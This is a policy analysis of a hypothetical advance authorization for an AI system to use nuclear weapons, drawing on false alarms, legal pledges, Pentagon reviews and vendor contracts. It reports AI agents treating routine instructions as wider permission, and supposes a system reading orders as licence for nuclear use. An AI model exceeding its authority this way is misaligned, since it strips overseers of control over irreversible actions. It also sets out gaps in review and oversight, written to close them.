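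A current AI system might also infer, as Petrov did, that five missiles make little sense as a first strike. Its designers would then have to let it disregard sensor readings it rated implausible. This would help in a case like 1983, but the system could also dismiss a real attack that looked odd, and its designers could not easily test whether it was more likely to make that mistake or to accept a false alarm.

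None of these alarms would have directly met an insufficiency trigger, because no conventional war was going on. The closest equivalent to the 1979 alarm would be an exercise about a collapsing front that someone loaded into the live system during a war. Armies run such exercises constantly. A false missile warning becomes obvious within about half an hour, when nothing lands, but a false report of a retreat could stay in the system's records for days if it came from an area where communications were already poor.

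### Patriot and the limits of supervision

The Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although people were supervising it. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The aircraft appeared to be heading for the battery, and the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The American crew fired with very little time to decide and poor communications with the rest of the air-defence network.

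Two days later, the warning equipment in an American F-16 showed that a Patriot radar was preparing to engage the plane. The pilot fired at the battery and damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt.

The third case, on 2 April, is the most relevant to an advance-authorization clause. A Patriot unit detected a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Its launchers were on standby and could not fire. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the commander ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The interceptors hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White. The commander formally had control over the launch but misunderstood what the order would do.

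The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in Iraq there were few such attacks and many friendly aircraft. With about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, the system had so many chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft that even a very low failure rate was likely to kill someone. An AI system authorized to use nuclear weapons when conventional forces seem to be failing would have the same problem if it assessed the war frequently, because each assessment would be another chance for error.

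According to the board, Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably destroyed every one. Turning off the automation could also have led to deaths, because a crew may have only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile. An officer confirming a forecast of defeat would have much more time, but would still need a separate source of information, which the crew in Kuwait largely lacked.

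People can also misread a situation that a machine has recorded correctly. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. This is one of the best cases for automation. An AI system that read the altitude correctly and warned the captain might have saved everyone on the airliner without needing any authority to fire.

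### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen of CNN disclosed the AI-related case that came closest to a confrontation between nuclear powers, which involved false intelligence about a Chinese ship. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

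The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

The analyst evidently accepted the chatbot's answer, and enough of the report's readers believed it to start preparing an operation. Schuler points to the report's familiar format, which made it look like conventional intelligence. Readers would normally assume such a report had been through the usual checks, but according to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

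The military came very close to acting on the report. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which all four sources said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials discovered the chatbot's mistake only when they looked more closely at the report just before the operation.

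One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war." That may overstate the danger, since China might only have protested a boarding. The account also depends on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

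The chatbot had no authority over any weapon, and people made every decision after its first answer. They nearly acted on the mistake, but they could still stop the operation because they had not delegated the decision to board. Under the invented clause, the AI system would use reports like this one to judge how the war was going. Unless each report described how it was produced, the system would have little basis for distinguishing a chatbot's guess from a confirmed observation. If several units asked similar chatbots about the same rumour, the system might even count their answers as independent confirmation.

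### Reading too much into an instruction

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had treated routine instructions as giving them more permission than was intended. A military system with a loosely worded authorization clause could make the same mistake during a war, when it would also receive hundreds of ordinary orders, such as to hold a river at any cost or to keep all options open. An officer knows that these orders don't authorize the use of nuclear weapons, but a system that already had permission to use "all available means" might treat one as confirmation that the permission now applied.

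A system that deliberately exploits a loophole to get around what it knows its leader wants may reveal this when researchers ask what it thinks the instruction means. But a test for deception would find nothing wrong with a system that honestly read its permission too broadly, because it will explain its action openly and believe that it complied. The commander of the Patriot unit wasn't trying to evade any rule either.

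A drafter could reduce the risk by stating that no other order can widen the permission, and by requiring the system to ask the leader whenever two instructions seem to combine into something new. But the system could misread these rules too. Only disconnecting it from the weapons would protect against misreadings that nobody anticipated.

### What the known cases leave out

None of the known nuclear false alarms led to a nuclear war, so the record can make human judgment look more reliable than it is. People caught the false alarm in 1979, the two in June 1980, and the one in 1983. If they had only a 50 percent chance of catching each alarm, they would still have had about a 6 percent chance of catching all four. Survivorship bias makes the record even harder to interpret, because if one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be few people left to study the others.

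The bias can also make machines look worse than they are. News reports rarely cover a system that correctly ignores a false track, or an officer whose hesitation made no difference. Nobody has a full count of how often automated systems performed well, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the failures described here.

Secrecy hides other cases. Petrov's story became widely known only in the 1990s, and the report about the Chinese ship took months to come out. Three Democratic senators then asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wanted investigators to find out whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. The senators wrote cautiously about the ship, referring to "potential AI-hallucination."

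The first explanation of a failure may also be wrong. The senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. But in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. Analysts had failed to recognize subtle changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or left it out of the database. Semafor argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. If so, the strike is better evidence for using AI to check targets than for excluding it from targeting.

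Few cases involving automated military systems come close to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and in none of those did a machine have to judge whether a conventional war was lost. The available examples of such judgments come from people. In February 2022, many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days of a Russian invasion, but the Ukrainian army held the city. An AI system using the same intelligence could easily have made the same forecast.

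## What current laws, pledges and contracts would allow

No publicly known law plainly forbids a leader from authorizing an AI system in advance to use nuclear weapons if conventional forces seem to be failing. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons, and a few of these promises, read naturally, would rule out such an authorization. But a promise that doesn't say when a person must decide can permit it, because the leader does make a decision, though before the facts that are supposed to justify it exist.

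### The American texts

The clearest promise is in the Biden administration's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use.

Under the invented clause, the critical action is the system's finding that conventional forces have failed. If the president has not yet decided, that finding informs the decision. If the president decided by signing, the finding is a necessary step in executing the decision. The posture review promises a human in the loop in both cases. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of the phrase supports this reading, because it requires a human operator to select and authorize specific targets, which a peacetime signature does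 not do. The posture review would therefore forbid the clause, but it is only one administration's policy, and a later president can replace it without asking Congress.

President Donald Trump's administration kept the promise but changed its wording in a May 2026 report to the review conference of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the new wording, the United States would retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The phrase "in all cases" makes it harder to argue that a desperate war is an exception. But the new wording omits "all actions critical to," so a government lawyer could argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough, such as an officer who checks incoming data. The new wording probably forbids the invented clause, which has nobody in the loop, but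 it might allow a version in which someone checks the data.

Congress has legislated on the subject once, in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" certain nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

This wording protects human action in carrying out a decision and assumes that the president has made one. Suppose an AI system finds that the condition is met and sends an order, and human crews launch the weapons. The crews' work is a positive human action in execution, so this version of the clause complies if the president's signature counts as the decision. A fully automatic version fits the section much less well, because its defender would have to argue that connecting the system to the weapons,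 perhaps years earlier, was the positive human action.

Section 1638 is also weak as law. It uses "should not" rather than the stronger "may not," and it has no penalty or ban on spending. The enacted wording does not go as far as its supporters wanted. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes it as ensuring that final authorization "remains firmly under human control."

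In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treated this as the same policy as section 1638, but the leaders' statement is about the decision, and the section is about carrying it out. Advance authorization is better read as a decision to let a machine decide, because nobody can decide to use nuclear weapons in a war that has not started. Someone defending it would reply that signing the authorization is the decision and that a human controlled it. The two leaders did not settle the point, and their statement binds neither country.

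### What the other governments have promised

In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times," however it uses AI. The phrase "at all times" is the strongest basis in any of the pledges for ruling out an authorization signed years earlier. But the prime minister's sealed letters to submarine commanders are also instructions written in advance, and Britain evidently regards them as consistent with political control. The letters differ greatly from advance authorization for an AI system because a human commander acts on them, but the pledge covers only political control.

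In a 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. France referred to this commitment in its report to the 2026 NPT conference. The argument about the American posture review also applies here, though "involvement" is a looser requirement than a human in the loop.

Russia's 2026 report is the most permissive. In an unofficial translation, it gives human judgment "a decisive role" in nuclear matters, with strict oversight by the highest leadership. A leader who chooses the trigger and signs the advance authorization plays a decisive role, and oversight does not require approval of each use. In 2024, Russia told the United Nations that it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. That objection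 has some merit, but international law does not define "decisive role" either.

In a November 2025 white paper, China called for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for weapons to be kept under control "to prevent unauthorized actions," but a strike under a signed clause would be authorized. India declared in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control," which raises the same question as the Biden–Xi statement. Both countries' older promises not to use nuclear weapons first are a stronger barrier, although India makes an exception for chemical and biological attacks. A strike triggered by the insufficiency of conventional forces would normally be a first use, so it would break those promises whether a person or an AI system launched it.

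Pakistan has made no such promise. It supports the principle of "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Pakistan has not explained what it thinks "meaningful" requires, but the word is hard to apply to an authorization signed before the circumstances are known.

Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea, by contrast, has a 2022 law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. That condition resembles a loss-of-contact trigger, and the law does not specify whether officers or machines would carry out the strike.

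| Text | Key wording | Legal force | Would it forbid the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Policy that a president can replace | Yes |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human in the loop "in all cases" | Policy that a president can replace | Probably, but perhaps not if an officer checks the data |
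| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution" | Statute, but only a statement of policy | Probably if launch is automatic, not if crews carry out the system's order |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | "Human control over the decision" | Political statement | Unclear |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | "Human political control" at all times | Government policy | Probably |
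| French commitment, 2022 and 2026 | "Human control and involvement" | Political commitment | Probably |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgment in a "decisive role" | Political statement | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" | Political statement | No, but the no-first-use pledge would |
| Indian statement, 2026 | Decisions "under human control" | Political statement | Unclear, but the no-first-use pledge would |
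| Pakistani statement to the UN | "Meaningful human control" | Support for a principle | Unclear |

These texts are short and can be read in more than one way, and a government that wanted the clause would choose whichever reading suited it. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, points out in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the pledges have no agreed definitions and no way to hold anyone accountable. One more sentence would fix the timing problem, for example: "A person must approve each use of nuclear weapons after the circumstances said to justify it have arisen." A British submarine commander acting on a sealed letter or one of Eisenhower's generals could satisfy this rule, but an AI system acting on a standing clause could not.

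### The bills that go further

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin's March 2026 bill would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for the "launch or detonation of nuclear weapons," according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). This wording covers the launch itself as well as the decision, so the ban would also apply to a system that carried out an earlier human choice.

The proposal with the best chance of becoming law is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text would categorically bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Members of both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023. On any ordinary reading, this wording would forbid the hypothetical advance authorization, because the system's finding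 that conventional forces are failing would start the launch. A lawyer could still argue that the president made the decision in advance and the system only recognized when its conditions were met. Congress could rule out this argument by defining "decision" to include any finding that triggers a launch.

The committee's ban would not cover nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also bar AI from that task, as Liang explains. Whether a ban covers targeting matters more for how large a nuclear war becomes than for who starts it, but a leader who receives a single AI-generated target list during a rout may approve it without asking for another.

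The House bill has less detail on autonomous weapons than the Senate's and leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress had not enacted either by early December.

Even if Congress enacted a ban, a president could claim that the Constitution doesn't let Congress tell the commander-in-chief how to reach or carry out a decision in war. Congress has firmer control over money, so a ban on spending funds to connect an AI system to nuclear launch would be harder to challenge, and auditors could check whether the Pentagon had obeyed it.

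### How the clause would reach the Pentagon's reviewers

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive leaves unclear what level is appropriate and who decides.

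*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the review's two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the system. Before operational use, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The paper also cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who reads "human judgment" as requiring a person to assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then act alone. A leader who signs in peacetime cannot assess an environment that doesn't exist yet. But if a general switched the system on during the war, that step might satisfy Sayler's reading.

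A clause could avoid this review. The Department of Defense excludes "systems that are not weapon systems" from the directive, an exclusion that could cover planning or command software even if its output leads to a launch order. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Adopting that definition would close much of the gap.

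Where the drafters put the clause also matters:

- In a war plan, it changes the orders and leaves the weapon as it was, so officials may see nothing new to review under a directive about weapons.
- In a classified annex, it may reach only a few readers, and the reviewers of the main plan may not know that the annex exists.
- In a system instruction, the text that tells a language model what role to play, a technician can add it after the reviewers have approved the model.

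The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an "urgent military need," and losing a war is such a need. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. Thirty days is much too long when the waiver covers a system that could use nuclear weapons the next day. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Pentagon can extend the waiver without sending a new notice.

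Outsiders would have little chance of noticing such an authorization. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that when journalists asked about reviews of these weapons, a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the process for "any particular weapon system."

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. No replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that the deadline left enough time to analyze how the changes might add to the danger, and warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents.

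The fiscal 2026 act orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but the assessment could miss an advance authorization for AI to use nuclear weapons. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, and a system for nuclear command might have a few dozen.

### Lawyers and fail-safe reviewers

The legal review of weapons is separate from the directive. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Britain and France are parties, though both have declared that the rules the protocol introduced do not apply to nuclear weapons.

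A lawyer who did see the clause would have serious objections. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of a particular attack, and nobody can do that at signing, when the targets and circumstances are still unknown. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. In the invented clause, "defeat" includes losses that fall far short of threatening a state's survival.

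Legal reviews of weapons normally cover the weapons themselves. The lawyers who conduct them may have finished reviewing the missile and warhead decades ago, and if the Pentagon treats the AI as command software, they get nothing new to review. Lawyers who review war plans are more likely to find the advance authorization, provided they receive every annex and the instructions engineers have given the AI.

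The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) urges every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent studies that a government repeats periodically to guard its nuclear and related systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the article, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind past reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can validate them.

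A fail-safe review has the best chance of catching the clause, because it covers the whole nuclear system and its reviewers don't work for the office that wrote the plan. But officials could argue that the strike falls outside the review's definition, since a strike the leader authorized in advance would be neither accidental nor unauthorized. Reviewers should treat a strike based on a false finding as inadvertent, because the leader never meant to authorize that. A technician could also change an instruction the day after a review ends, so reviewers would need a record of every instruction the system has received since the last review, and the right to compare it with the signed plan.

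### "Any lawful use"

Companies that supply AI can also set limits through their contracts. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how well such limits hold when the customer is a government that wants to move quickly.

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January that AI vendors must allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company in February and March, and the two sides went to court.

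Anthropic refused on technical grounds to let its models power autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for them. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its other terms. The Pentagon wanted "full, unrestricted access" to the models, though it was not publicly known to be using Claude in any autonomous weapon.

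The Pentagon argues partly that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights because they, unlike a company's executives, answer for it. A military that needs a vendor's permission may also discover mid-operation that the vendor disagrees with it. The Pentagon's other concern was speed. Hegseth's January memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning the risk that a model does not do what its users intend.

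Neither side's terms would rule out the hypothetical clause. Like "all available means," the phrase "any lawful use" depends for its meaning on something outside the contract. No American statute clearly prohibits the clause, so a contract that permits any lawful use would arguably permit it. If Congress enacts the Senate committee's ban, the same contract will exclude the clause without being amended.

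Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons is more specific but also has gaps. It surely covers a system that fires nuclear weapons by itself, but it might not cover one that reports conventional failure and sends an order to human crews, even though that report would decide whether the war turned nuclear. The limit is also based on what AI can do "today," so the company might reasonably lift it once models become more reliable. People could still object that nobody had approved the strike after learning the facts.

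The June memorandum then strengthened the government's position by ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Contracts must also prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval (Small Wars Journal, 2026). This is reasonable, since a company should not be able to switch off part of a country's defences during a war. But it also means that a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault in a model connected to nuclear forces could not withdraw the model without permission from the government relying on it.

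A private contract is a poor place to put this limit, because the government can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms, and the public may never see those terms. Companies can still contribute their knowledge of how their models fail, which officials often lack. A contract could require the vendor to report known faults to the people who review the nuclear system, without giving the vendor a veto.

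### Rules for a safer draft

A government that wanted some of the benefits of planning ahead could follow six rules, each addressing a fault in the texts, the review process or the old orders to commanders.

| Rule | Fault it corrects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each use when it arises | The signer decides before the facts exist | Delay, and a less automatic threat |
| The conditions are measurable | The system defines words like "defeat" | An enemy can stop just short of them |
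| The authority expires | Orders outlive the plan behind them | It may lapse during a crisis |
| Named officials review the text and the system | An annex or instruction escapes review | More people know the secret |
| Each new leader signs again | A leader inherits an unread order | A gap at the start of a term |
| Officials regularly test revocation | A cancellation may not reach every copy | Tests interrupt service and create a target |

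An order that followed these rules might read:

> When enemy forces have held the named city for 72 hours, the system shall report this to the president. Only the president, or a lawful successor, may then order the use of nuclear weapons. No other order, annex or system instruction may widen this permission. It ends after 90 days, when the president leaves office, or when technicians replace the model.

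If a person must approve any use of nuclear weapons at the time, the clause is no longer a standing authorization. It becomes a standing order to report, with a decision already prepared. A government that rejects live approval could still adopt the other five rules, which would make the clause less dangerous but would not fix its central fault.

Live approval also needs a reliable record of who gave it. An amendment by Representative Ronny Jackson, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026), would start a pilot program on technology that authenticates human authorization of consequential actions and traces it to a person. Kimball suggests building "firebreaks" into the equipment to automatically block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would still work if someone quietly added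 a clause to an annex, but engineers would have to ensure it never blocked a president's genuine order.

Measurable conditions let officers check the system's report, but they share the weaknesses of the earlier clause about a captured city.

The right expiry period depends on how quickly the technology and the war plan change. A ninety-day period would require officials to review the text four times a year, and they might start renewing it without reading it. A one-year period would mean fewer renewals, but several new models could appear in that time. As a precedent, the June memorandum caps waivers from its contract rules at one year.

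Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is the best model for naming reviewers. Before the military could use a high-consequence AI system in operations, an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. That official would need realistic test results, a legal review, a list of known failures, and clear procedures for overriding the system. Congress would learn the names of the accountable people 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. A nuclear clause should not allow notice after deployment, because a war could become nuclear within 48 hours.

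Named reviewers also need the resources to do their work. Liang notes that the Senate bill would assign much of the testing of autonomous systems to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Each new British prime minister writes new letters to the submarine commanders, and officials destroy the old ones unopened. An American president could similarly sign a new advance authorization for the AI system on the first day in office, but a new leader who has had one short briefing may simply sign what a predecessor signed. It would be safer for the old authorization to end at the handover and for the new president to renew it only after working through several hypothetical crises with the reviewers. Until then, the system would have no advance authorization, although the president could still order nuclear use directly.

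To test revocation, officials would have to cancel the authority without warning the operators and then check that every copy of the system had lost its access. They should repeat the test with some communication links switched off. Each test takes the system out of service for a while, and an enemy that learned how cancellation works could try to forge a cancellation order. But a forged cancellation would do much less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike, so designers should make the authority easier to cancel than to use.

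### When approval might come too late

The strongest military objection to these rules is that a president's live approval may come too late. An army may collapse faster than its staff can explain the situation to the president, and nuclear weapons near the front could fall into enemy hands before an answer arrives. The president might also be asleep, in the air or unwilling to face the decision. By the time approval comes, the target may have moved or the strike may no longer save anything.

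Requiring live approval will sometimes mean that a country loses a chance to use nuclear weapons when its leader would have wanted to. Planners can reduce the delay by briefing the president as the front weakens, agreeing on options in advance and keeping successors ready to decide. AI could help by preparing the options and keeping the briefing up to date. Crews can move weapons at risk of capture to the rear or disable them instead of firing them.

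Planners would have the most trouble if the president and every successor were out of reach while the army was collapsing. The Eisenhower administration let a few generals decide whether to use nuclear weapons in that situation, and a government that insists on preparing for it today could give a named commander narrow, temporary authority to do the same. This delegation would have all the dangers of the Eisenhower orders, but a person who knows what is happening would have to approve the strike, and most of the current pledges would allow such a delegation.

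Requiring the president's approval at the time of use cannot satisfy someone who wants the advance authorization clause because the president might refuse. A government with that motive would have to defend the clause openly as a way to use nuclear weapons against the wishes of the president in office, and it could hardly claim that the decision was still under human control.
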